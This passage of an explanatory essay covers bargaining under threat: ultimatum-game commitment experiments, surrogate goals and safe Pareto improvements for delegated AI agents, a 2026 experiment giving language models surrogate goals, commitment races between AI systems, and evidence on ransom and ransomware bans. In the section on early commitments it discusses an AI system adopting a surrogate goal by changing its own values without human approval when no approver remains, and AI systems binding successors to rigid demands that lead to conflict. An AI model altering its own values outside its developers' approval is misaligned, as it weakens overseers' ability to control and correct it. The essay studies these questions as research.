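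Many real disputes contain both problems. The owner of the used car, which is worth $5,000 to him, is protecting himself when he refuses a lower offer. If he also refuses offers above $5,000, he is competing for a share of the gain from the sale.

### What people do when they can commit

Chlaß and Miettinen tested how far people would exploit this advantage. They had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros in pairs, in whole-euro amounts. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so a deal gained the pair 10 euros in total. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner each round.

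A third of the players played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the responder set a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer could not see. In the next version, the responder committed to a minimum that the proposer saw before making an offer. In the last version, both players committed at the same time, saw each other's commitments, and then played the ultimatum game, choosing among the options their commitments left open. All commitments were unbreakable.

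If players care only about money, the proposer should take all 12 euros in the ordinary game. A responder who can commit should claim 10 and leave the proposer the 2 euros it would have got anyway. When both can commit, many divisions are possible in equilibrium, but the proposer gains nothing by committing, because it does at least as well by waiting to see the responder's minimum and offering that amount. A responder who expects this should again claim 10.

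No responder claimed 10 euros. The average commitment across the two versions was about 6.4 euros, and the most common was an even split of 6. This estimate treats a commitment of 6 as somewhere between 6 and 7, so the simple average was probably closer to 6. Proposers in the ordinary game, who were in the same strategic position, were much greedier. Seven of them tried to keep 10 euros or more, 39 times in all.

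When both players could commit, proposers committed too, although they had nothing to gain by it. By the last rounds, almost everybody in both roles was committing to 5 or 6 euros. Responders claimed about a third of a euro less than when only they could commit. Chen and colleagues had found that responders ignored information about the proposer's own minimum, so the two experiments gave different results on whether people respond to the risk of a clash.

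The power to commit raised responders' earnings without significantly changing proposers'. By the final round, responders were earning about 2.3 euros more than in the ordinary game when only they could commit, and about 2.4 euros more when both players could. The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit and 26 points more likely when both could, and nearly all the late rounds in both versions ended in a deal. According to the paper's conclusion, responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but the difference was not significant in the paper's own analysis.

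A dislike of unequal outcomes does not explain these results on its own, because it should have restrained proposers just as much in the ordinary game. Random mistakes could explain the modest claims when only responders committed, but not why proposers chose to commit to an even split. Chlaß and Miettinen prefer two other explanations. People may return the favor when somebody leaves them good options, or care about having as much freedom to choose as the other player. A questionnaire on moral reasoning gave some support to the second explanation.

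Other experiments have found similar restraint. Poulsen reports that when Fershtman and Gneezy let responders hire a delegate under a visible contract, the responders' share rose from 39.2% to 48.8%, and none chose the contract that would have demanded nearly everything. In an experiment Poulsen ran with Jonathan Tan, proposers could find out the responder's minimum before making an offer. Many chose not to look and offered half. Many of those who looked refused to offer most of the money, even when the responder had committed to the highest possible minimum.

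A responder who had claimed 10 euros in Jena might therefore have met a lot of resistance. A proposer would have lost nothing by refusing that claim, and only 1 euro by refusing a claim of 9. The players also had an even split to aim for and up to 16 rounds to reach it. Both are missing from a commitment race between two parties who meet once and have no obvious halfway point between their demands.

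## Limiting the harm when a threat is carried out

In the blackmail game, when a refusal policy fails to deter a committed threatener, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 11. Some researchers have looked for ways to reduce these losses without requiring either side to give in more often.

### Surrogate goals

One way to limit the harm is to adopt a surrogate goal, which is an added goal meant to draw threats away from what its owner cares about. Thwarting the surrogate goal does the owner no harm. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the method in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wants to prevent disastrous conflicts between AI systems. Baumann named it in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

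In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her own values so that she cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out that threat, she survives. People can rarely choose to care about such a thing, so Baumann thought the method would suit advanced AI systems better.

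The target in the blackmail game could hand its decisions to an artificial agent that treats the threatener burning 10 of its own money as seriously as the harm of 100. The threatener can then threaten either the harm or the burning. Either threat costs it 10 to carry out, and the agent is equally likely to pay, so the threatener's payoffs are the same as before. But if the agent refuses and the threatener burns its money, the target loses nothing it originally cared about.

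With these figures, the threatener has no reason to prefer burning money to inflicting the harm. The target can create a reason by having the agent take the burning of 9 as seriously as the harm. The threatener then loses slightly less by carrying out a threat, so the refusal rate needed to deter threats rises from 78% to just under 80%.

The table compares the target's average losses under three policies, assuming that the threatener has bound itself to carry out whatever it threatens. The surrogate goal is the original one, with 10 to burn.

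| The threatener | Never yields, no surrogate goal | Pays half the time, with surrogate goal | Never yields, with surrogate goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the policy and uses the substitute threat if there is one | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrongly expects payment and uses the substitute threat if there is one | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrongly expects payment and threatens the real harm anyway | 100 | 70 | 100 |

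Never yielding is better than the surrogate goal alone when the threatener knows the policy, because it prevents the threat, but worse when the threatener has misjudged the target. Combining the two gives the best result in both cases, but the surrogate goal makes no difference if the threatener ignores the substitute.

The surrogate goal also helps a target that refuses only some of the time. If the target refuses half the time, its average loss falls from 70 to 20, which is less than it would lose by always paying. If it refuses 77% of the time, just short of what deters the threatener, its average loss falls from 86.2 to 9.2. A target that always pays gains nothing from a surrogate goal, because threats against it are never carried out.

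Baumann suggests going further and choosing a substitute that the target would like. For example, the agent might be made to hate seeing the threatener give 10 to a hospital, so that carrying out the threat would pay for medical care. He considers this version especially fragile. The agent must also object only to donations made to carry out a threat, so that it doesn't start campaigning against hospital donations in general.

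### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed a more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that is certain to leave each of them at least as well off as before. The certainty matters because the parties may have no idea how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or hold back, and can send either an army or only the country's leader.

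| What the representatives do | Both send armies | Both send only leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands it and the other holds back | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both hold back | 1 each | 1 each |

If only one country sends an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so by default both representatives send armies. The countries can do better by telling their representatives to send only leaders, but to treat a clash between leaders as worth −3. The representatives then face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs. The outcome changes only if they would have gone to war in the original game, in which case their leaders now make rival claims and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

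The representatives need the instruction to treat the clash as a disaster. If they used the true payoffs for leaders, demanding the desert would always be better than holding back, so both would demand it and each would get 1. A country that would have got 2 in the original game would then be worse off, so the improvement would no longer be safe.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, that removing such options doesn't affect how the representatives play, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Their argument does not depend on knowing how likely war is. If the representatives played the symmetric equilibrium, for example, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time. War would break out in one game in 16, and the new instructions would raise each country's average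 payoff from 0.75 to 1.

Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones. Otherwise, one country could promise to send only its leader and then send an army. But a surrogate goal requires only one side to change its agent's instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a unilateral improvement.

Simulated conflict is another example. The two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and abide by the result. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, each would lose 30 by fighting a war, and the first side would win 60% of the time. On average, a real war is worth 30 to the first side and 10 to the second, while a simulated one is worth 60 and 40. Whichever side wins, both are 30 better off than in a real war with the same winner. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat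 as a historical precedent, though with important differences.

None of these arrangements requires the parties to agree on what is fair. Ann and Ben can hold different theories of fairness and make incompatible demands, and still both want less harm done if they fail to agree.

### What makes a substitute threat work

The threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. If Bob thinks Alice's interest in platinum spheres is a trick, he will threaten her life as before. Baumann points out that she is then no worse off than if she had never adopted the goal, because she still responds to death threats in the same way. But once she has adopted it, she has a reason to keep it secret, since anyone who learns of it can use it against her. Announcing the change is therefore easier before she makes it. An AI system could have the goal from the start, and a threatener that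 can run an accurate copy of the system could check whether it cares about the goal.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies arrangements that rely on promises other players can check by watching the game. In disarmament, for example, a player promises not to take certain actions. One country, Bobbesia, can see whether another, Aliceland, sent an army, but would have more trouble telling how much Aliceland's representative minded a clash of leaders.

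The agent also has to keep its surrogate goal. Yudkowsky objected that an agent that now cares about platinum spheres has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to delete the first. Baumann answered that the agent should also care about keeping its altered values. An agent that follows a policy chosen in advance, as some logical decision theories recommend, might not need altered values, because its policy could be to take substitute threats seriously.

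Even a threatener who believes the surrogate goal is real may prefer the original threat. The resources each threat requires can differ from one threatener to another, and the target may not know them. Baumann calls this private information a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and models it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019).

Suppose one threatener can do the harm at a cost of 5 instead of 10. Against a target that pays half the time, it gains 16.5 on average by threatening the harm and 14 by threatening to burn 10, so it chooses the harm. The agent could get this threatener to switch by taking a threat to burn 5 as seriously as a threat to burn 10. But every threatener could then use the cheaper threat, and to deter them the agent would have to refuse about 87% of the time instead of 78%.

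The law can create a similar difference. Death threats are illegal and threats to make platinum spheres probably aren't, so Alice's surrogate goal may attract people who would never have threatened her life. If the substitute is less attractive to threaten than the original, threateners may ignore it or punish Alice for adopting it. Baumann therefore wants the surrogate goal to leave threats exactly as attractive as they were, which would be hard to maintain if, say, the price of platinum changed.

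An original threat may also influence more people. If Alice's relatives would pay to save her life but don't care about her sphere, Bob gets more by threatening to kill her. An extorter who wants to frighten other targets has the same reason to do real harm, unless burning the money would alarm those targets just as much.

### Why the target must not become bolder

A surrogate goal spares the target real harm when it refuses, which tempts it to refuse more often. Suppose the target pays half the time when somebody threatens the real harm, but only 20% of the time when somebody threatens to burn 10. The threatener gains 14 on average from the first threat and loses 1 on average from the second, so it will go back to threatening the real harm. To prevent this, the target must be as willing to concede to the substitute threat as to the original one.

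The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. An agent might make the same demands whether or not the other side joins a safe arrangement, but have set them higher because it expected the other side to join. For example, it might demand 60% of a disputed resource from everybody, when it would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side would not take part. The other side may then have reason to stay out. Researchers disagree about whether an agent must avoid raising its demands in this way, or only avoid demanding more from those who join.

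The same question arises in the blackmail game if the target adopts a surrogate goal and then decides never to yield. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before any policy that threateners would dislike, so that the goal also deflects their punishment for the policy. But if the target became stricter only because refusing had become harmless, the surrogate goal has changed its willingness to concede. A target that always refuses may also struggle to show that it cares about the burned money, since a target that didn't care would behave the same way.

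The parties can also disagree about which safe arrangement to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who submit programs that can respond to each other. According to the Center's agenda, the paper gives conditions under which each player prefers to join an arrangement that leaves nobody worse off than fully conceding to the other side would. In the $10 game, if both players demanded $6, each would be sure of at least $4 instead of nothing, but if both demanded $9, each would be sure of only $1.

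These results depend on what the players believe about people who stay out. In particular, players must not expect them to bargain harder against those who join. The agenda also identifies a flaw in one of the paper's procedures. The procedure offers the fallback unconditionally, so the other side loses little by demanding more.

### An experiment with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues reported the first experiment on giving surrogate goals to language models. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat against the model's user and a substitute threat in which the threatener would burn the same amount of its own money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumors in the ordinary version and to burn its own money in the substitute.

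The researchers wanted each model to give in to the substitute as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared four methods:

- A simple prompt told the model to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the intended answers.
- A three-step procedure had the model detect a substitute threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one and answer the rewritten version.
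- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely. The three-step procedure was almost as close, and the simple prompt was much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt changed them more. Models learned better from their own earlier answers than from those of the more capable GPT-4.

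The researchers used another 1,216 scenarios to check whether models would now try to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. The figures below are rough conversions from the squared differences they measured.

| Method | Change in the chance of acting to save the money |
| --- | --- |
| Three-step procedure | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
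| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt sometimes lowered scores considerably. Claude 3 Opus did much worse with the prompt, mostly because the model refused more questions, but the similarly capable GPT-4 did not. The researchers favored the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects.

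The results appeared two years after the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the models were already old. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might follow a simple prompt more reliably, or they might respond differently to threats in the first place.

In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. That would have made the task trivial, since such a model already treats both kinds of threat alike. Some models also gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers wrote instructions to correct both tendencies, so the results measure how well a model can copy a given pattern of concessions, not how it would respond without guidance.

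The experiment tested only how targets respond, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose the substitute threat. Each scenario also had an obvious substitute and only two possible responses. If, for example, the restaurant owner could also answer the rumors with advertisements of his own, it would be unclear what he should do about burned money.

### Threats continue, and early commitments can get in the way

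Surrogate goals are not meant to reduce the number of threats. If a target receives ten threats and pays half the time, a surrogate goal cuts its average total loss from 700 to 200, but the target still receives ten threats. Baumann acknowledges that the target keeps losing money to extortion and that threateners may use it to become more powerful. The target still needs a refusal policy strict enough to make threats unprofitable.

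A hasty commitment can also rule out a safe substitute for fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource before seeing that the other has done the same. If the commitments don't allow a substitute, such as a simulated war, the successors have to fight. This makes commitment races more dangerous, because the pressure to commit first leaves less time to include a substitute.

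The order of commitments may matter even without a race. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal first will care about the substitute threats its demands may provoke when it chooses them. But someone who chooses the demands first, knowing that a later agent will have a surrogate goal, has less to lose by demanding too much. The Center considers it arguable, but not settled, that surrogate goals work only if they come before other bargaining commitments.

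Developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. In one of the Center's examples, a company forbids its AI system from changing its own values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The company could have avoided this with an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is available to ask.

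The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it is not confident enough to rely on this. It plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements, and to persuade AI companies to preserve the option where this takes little effort. It also wants to use AI systems for some of the research, although its staff have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

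### Keeping a small clash small

The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a different approach for players who have already made incompatible demands. Each player commits to a share before looking at the other's claim. If the claims overlap, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share its own claim left for them, then destroys an additional amount equal to half of what it lost relative to its own claim.

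Suppose both players claim $5.10 of the $10. Each first limits the other to $4.90, which leaves both short of their claims, so each destroys a little more. They end up with $4.70 each and waste 60 cents. With ordinary fixed minimums of $5.10, they would have lost the whole $10.

The further destruction discourages greed. Without it, a player facing a claim of $5.10 would get $4.90 whether they claimed $5.10 or $7, and claiming $7 would get them more if the other player turned out to want only $3. With it, claiming $7 against $5.10 leaves them with $2.80 and the other player with 90 cents. The proposal is much less useful when both players are greedy. If both claim $6, they get $2 each, and if both claim $6.67 or more, they get nothing.

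The author originally argued that players could avoid exploitation by not simulating each other until they had committed. The author expressed some doubt about this in April 2025, and three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw. A player might decide to yield to an opponent who had committed not to yield before learning that the player would. This exception seems harmless because it doesn't reward anybody for exploiting it on purpose. But if enough players adopt it, those who commit without first simulating their opponents will benefit, and the race to commit may start again.

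A commenter replied that players can punish an opponent's earlier decision to become immovable, even when they can't tell why the opponent is immovable. The author thought this might better explain how such races could end fairly, but had become less sure that they end fairly at all. The author still defended a narrower claim, that the rule can stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster if both sides have chosen similar commitments.

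## What ransom bans and no-concession policies have achieved

Since 1973, the United States has refused, at least officially, to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers. Other governments have promised the same, and Italy has frozen the assets of kidnap victims' families. Some governments now forbid public bodies to pay ransomware gangs. These policies are the closest thing to a field test of whether refusing deters extortion.

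### What deterrence would look like in the data

If a refusal policy deters, the people it covers are attacked less often, but those who are attacked anyway will probably fare worse. In the blackmail game, a target who refuses loses 100 if the threat is carried out, while one who pays loses 40. A high death rate among hostages covered by the policy is therefore a harm of the policy, but it isn't evidence of whether the policy deters.

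The effect of a policy is the difference between the number of attacks people suffer under it and the number the same people would have suffered under another policy. Nobody can observe the second number, because a kidnapper who decides not to seize an American leaves no record. Researchers can compare a country with itself at different times or with other countries, but Americans abroad don't travel to the same places in the same numbers as Swiss or French people.

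The number of kidnappings is also small. Jenkins's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), a review for the American research institute RAND, draws on a terrorism database that lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, or about eight a year, with yearly totals from one to 19. Even if the risk never changed, chance alone would make the total vary between about three and 13 in most years. If a new policy reduced the average from eight to six, researchers would need roughly 14 years of records before the policy and 14 after it to distinguish the drop from chance, but the database has only three full years before the American policy began.

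### How the American policy works

In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this, he said the government would not give in to blackmail. The hostage-takers heard his remarks on the news and, hours later, killed both Americans and a Belgian official. According to Jenkins, Nixon's reply about this single incident became general policy.

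The U.S. no-concessions policy was not originally meant to deter kidnapping. When guerrillas kidnapped American diplomats in Latin America around 1970, the United States wanted the local government to take responsibility for freeing them, and it tacitly approved when several governments released prisoners in exchange.

The policy also binds only the American government. Families and employers may pay, although officials discourage it, and other governments have made concessions for American hostages. In 1985, hijackers holding an American airliner in Lebanon demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some of them during the negotiations, saying this was unrelated, and another 700 after the last hostages were free. A kidnapper deciding whether to seize an American cares about the chance of getting something from anyone, so even if the American government keeps its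 word, the kidnapper may still have a good chance of being paid.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Brazil's experience suggests that concessions encourage more kidnappings. In September 1969, urban guerrillas exchanged the American ambassador for 15 prisoners. Over the next 15 months, they or similar groups seized the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador. The government gave in each time, releasing 40 prisoners for the German and 70 for the Swiss.

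In Argentina, the government refused concessions from the start, and the guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. The companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's government also refused, but kidnappings continued, many of them for publicity. RAND researchers who compared these countries in the 1970s found little connection between a government's policy on concessions and whether kidnappings continued. Kidnapping declined in all three countries after the authorities crushed the groups responsible, often brutally.

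The main statistical study is *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). They sorted countries into three groups: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay, most of which are also in the European Union. They then estimated how the monthly number of kidnappings in each group changed after terrorists won concessions, using a model in which the pattern can shift at dates inferred from the data.

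Jenkins reports how often kidnappers in their data won concessions.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues concluded that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978.

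The university's press release, Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), presents the 87% as a comparison between countries that negotiated and countries that did not pay. According to the passages Jenkins quotes, the 87% is the increase that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by refusing. The figure therefore depends on the model's estimate of what would have happened to Americans and Britons if their governments had conceded more.

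Concessions and later kidnappings can also rise together for other reasons. A group that moves into a region with many European visitors will probably seize more of them and collect more ransoms, even if the ransoms don't affect how many people it seizes. Jenkins mentions that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa after 2001, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

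Sandler summed up the findings this way: each hostage a government gets back by giving in leads to about one more being taken. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) cites an earlier estimate by Sandler and Brandt of two or three more. With the payoffs in the blackmail game, refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one and a half later demands, so the target should pay if the newer estimate is right and refuse if the older one is.

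### Comparing countries

By contrast, *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the American policy institute New America, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Its researchers used public sources to list 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons.

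The American total is hard to interpret because the United States has a far larger population than the other three countries and a different presence abroad. France and the United Kingdom are easier to compare because their populations are about the same size. Their totals are almost equal, even though France has reportedly paid ransoms and the United Kingdom has refused to. This counts against a large deterrent effect, though such an effect could be hidden if British citizens spent more time in dangerous places.

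A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center supports New America's findings. It found that a hostage's nationality seemed to affect what happened after the kidnapping but not who was kidnapped. Kidnappings of French citizens did not rise noticeably, despite France's reputation for paying.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. New America counted 225 American hostages through 2016, including those taken by pirates. The data used by Brandt and colleagues cover politically motivated kidnappings and end in 2013. According to Horner, they include 84 American victims since 2001.

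The studies also made different comparisons. New America compared totals across countries, while Brandt and colleagues looked at what followed concessions within each group of countries. Both results could be right if ransoms make kidnapping Westerners more attractive in general. Suppose a group seizes whichever foreigners it can reach and sometimes receives a large ransom from a European government. It then has reason to seize more foreigners, including Americans. Concessions would cause more kidnappings, but some of the victims would come from countries that refuse to concede, so those countries' totals would look no better. Loertscher and Milton found little evidence that kidnappers choose particular nationalities, but they thought ransoms might encourage groups to expand their operations.

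This explanation doesn't support the claim that Americans and Britons are safer because their own governments refuse to make concessions. Brandt and colleagues think they are, but the other two studies found no sign of it. Jenkins considers the statistical results robust but wants a closer look at other circumstances that may have affected them. He finds the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, though he admits he is on "soft ground".

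### What refusing costs the hostages

New America found that among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from European Union countries other than the United Kingdom eventually went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State held 16 continental Europeans in Syria and released 14. Of its four American hostages there, it murdered three, and the fourth died in captivity.

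Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. If the whole difference came from the policy of refusing concessions, that policy would have to reduce kidnappings by about three-quarters to save lives. The largest reduction estimated by Brandt and colleagues is much smaller. If 100 citizens of a refusing country are kidnapped, and 187 would have been if it made concessions, refusing leads to 47 deaths, compared with about 22 under a policy of concessions.

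But jihadists might kill many Americans even if Washington paid. If paying would lead to 187 American hostages instead of 100, refusing saves lives only if the captors would still kill more than a quarter of the 187. Jenkins thinks that hostility toward the United States is a major reason for the high American death rate. But jihadists are also hostile to France, and they release French hostages much more often.

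France provides a more direct comparison because it changed its policy. In 2010, al-Qaeda's North African branch killed the aid worker Michel Germaneau after a failed rescue, and President Sarkozy then promised fewer ransoms and more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that rescue attempt. However, five of the 12 victims, including Germaneau, died during rescue attempts or in reprisals for attempted or threatened raids, so refusing to pay did not cause all the additional deaths. France also kept paying some ransoms.

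Al-Qaeda's affiliates collected $125 million in ransoms between 2008 and 2014, according to The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018). Some of that money may have paid for attacks on people other than the hostages. But *Paying Terrorist Ransoms*, which reviews practice in 20 countries and includes three case studies, found no consistent relationship between ransom payments and terrorist attacks.

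### Italy's freeze on families' assets

Italy tried to stop families from paying kidnappers. The authorities could already freeze a family's assets when they thought it useful, and a law of March 1991 required them to do so. The law also restricted insurance against kidnapping. These measures resemble the case in the theory where a target puts its money out of reach so that it cannot give in later.

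Kidnapping in Italy fell sharply, but most of the decline came before the ransom law. Barbieri and Mete (2021) counted kidnappings for ransom by all groups, although their study, *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, centers on the Calabrian mafia.

| Period | Kidnappings | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–1984 | 511 | 46 |
| 1985–1994 | 102 | 10 |

After 1994, the crime largely disappeared. The second period contains six full years before the law, so the law cannot have caused the fall from 46 cases a year to about ten, though it may have helped to end the remaining cases. Barbieri and Mete treat the law as one of several factors, including the growing drug trade, which offered the mafia more money at less risk, and political pressure on the government to protect victims. Jenkins says that Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for a time "with little apparent effect."

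Detotto and colleagues studied whether the law changed how long kidnappers kept their victims. In their model, the family's offer rises each day as it becomes more desperate and finds more cash. The kidnapper waits as long as the expected increase is worth the cost of guarding the victim and the risk of arrest, escape or death. Freezing assets could therefore lengthen or shorten captivity. A lower first offer gives the kidnapper a reason to hold out longer, but slower later increases give him a reason to settle sooner.

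They tested this with 134 victims who survived kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. Captivity lasted from 1 to 325 days, averaging just under two months, and was significantly shorter after the law. The authors' measure of the chance of arrest had no significant effect. But they left out 28 victims who died, because they were studying how long captivity lasted before a victim came home. The shorter captivities therefore don't show that the law was safe for victims. If it had led kidnappers to kill some victims they would otherwise have held for months, the average among survivors would also have fallen.

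Penalties changed during the same decades, which makes the law's effect harder to isolate. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that hostage deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, because murder then added less to a kidnapper's punishment. The trend reversed when Italy raised the penalty for killing a hostage. The same economists wrote in the encyclopedia article *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019) that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may affect how many victims die and how long captivity lasts.

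### Bans on paying ransomware gangs

In 2021, North Carolina became the first American state to forbid its agencies and local governments from paying ransomware gangs. The law also forbids them from communicating with the attackers. Florida banned payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities in 2022.

Researchers could measure the effect by comparing attacks on local governments in these two states with attacks in neighboring states, before and after the bans. They would need a consistent count, because Florida's law also made public bodies report ransomware attacks, and the recorded number could rise even if the true number fell. They would also have to account for attacks that moved to hospitals, schools or companies outside the bans.

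The British government has proposed a wider ban. In January 2025, the Home Office began consulting on three measures:

- Public bodies, including local councils, and the operators of regulated critical infrastructure would not be allowed to pay. Central government departments already face such a ban.
- Other victims would have to tell the authorities before paying, and the authorities could block some payments.
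- Victims would have to report attacks.

Quinn, in *UK Gov To Crack Down on Ransomware Payouts*, reports that 72% of respondents supported the ban and that the government intended to proceed with its plans. In February 2026, *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*, a review by the law firm Goodwin, still described the measures as proposals.

The ban is meant to make British public services unattractive to criminals who want money. *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting*, an article on Mondaq, which republishes commentary by law firms and other advisers, says the assumption that it will do so "remains untested." *Will you have to report paying a ransom?*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, asks whether gangs would instead target the suppliers of the organizations covered by the ban. Goodwin reports that attackers already use small suppliers as a way into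 larger organizations.

A smaller share of ransomware victims seems to be paying, even without a ban. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, reported that 85% of the victims in its cases paid in early 2019 and 25% in late 2024. These are a vendor's figures, and victims who hire a negotiator may not be typical. Victims may be refusing more often because better backups reduce what they lose by not paying.

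The threatener in the blackmail game gives up when the payment rate falls to 22%, so a rate of 25% would nearly deter it. But carrying out the threat costs that threatener 10, whereas a ransomware gang has already locked the files when it makes its demand, and leaving them locked costs it almost nothing. If that cost is zero and the other figures stay the same, the payment rate has to fall to 2.5% before attacks stop being profitable. A fall from 85% to 25% cuts the gang's average income per attack from 34 to 10, but each attack still costs it only 1.

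The same arithmetic applies to a partial ban. Suppose it covers a fifth of all victims and a quarter of victims would otherwise pay. If everybody obeys the ban, the share of victims who pay falls to 20%, and attacking at random is still very profitable. The ban can therefore protect the public bodies it covers only if gangs recognize them and choose to leave them alone.

Organizations that obey a ban have to deal with attacks without the option of paying. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* gives the example of an attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals. The authorities found that the disruption contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result. Ransomware negotiators told TechRepublic that some attackers might respond to a ban with more aggressive or more personal threats, and that a ban would not affect those who want to steal data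 or cause disruption for political reasons.

### Do real attackers meet the conditions for deterrence?

**Recognizing refusers.** Kidnappers often don't know whom they are seizing. In some countries, criminal gangs take any foreigner they can and sell the hostage to a terrorist group, which decides what to do based on the hostage's nationality. In 18 of the 356 American cases, the kidnappers were remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, who probably knew nothing about American policy.

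Argentina's guerrillas, by contrast, could easily tell an official from an executive, and they moved to the victims who would pay. A ban on ransomware payments by public bodies has a similar advantage, because anyone can find out that a city council is a public body. But a gang that breaks in wherever it finds a weakness may not check who the victim is until it has done the damage.

Terrorists can gain from killing a hostage whose government refuses to make concessions. *Closing the Gap*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, says that they abuse such hostages to put pressure on governments that do negotiate. The Islamic State held Americans and Europeans together in Syria, so murdering Americans may have helped it collect ransoms for the others. Captors who gain enough in this way have reason to threaten even a target that is certain to refuse.

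Publicity can have the same effect. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an opinion piece, argues that most terrorist groups take hostages mainly for intimidation and propaganda. The Islamic State made no ransom demands for 17 of its hostages in Syria until at least November 2013, many months after seizing them. It then reportedly demanded 100 million euros for the American journalist James Foley, an amount that suggests it was not very interested in a deal. Sandler expects Americans to remain the leading target whatever their government does, but thinks concessions would make things worse.

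Ransomware gangs that only want money have less to gain from hurting a victim who won't pay, unless the damage frightens others into paying. If they are sure that public bodies cannot pay, harming one helps them only by frightening victims the ban doesn't cover.

G8 leaders have pledged not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but The Monkey Cage reports significant evidence of cheating, with France, Spain and Switzerland said to be the worst offenders in Europe. RUSI argues that when only some governments follow a ban, kidnappers come to expect and demand higher ransoms.

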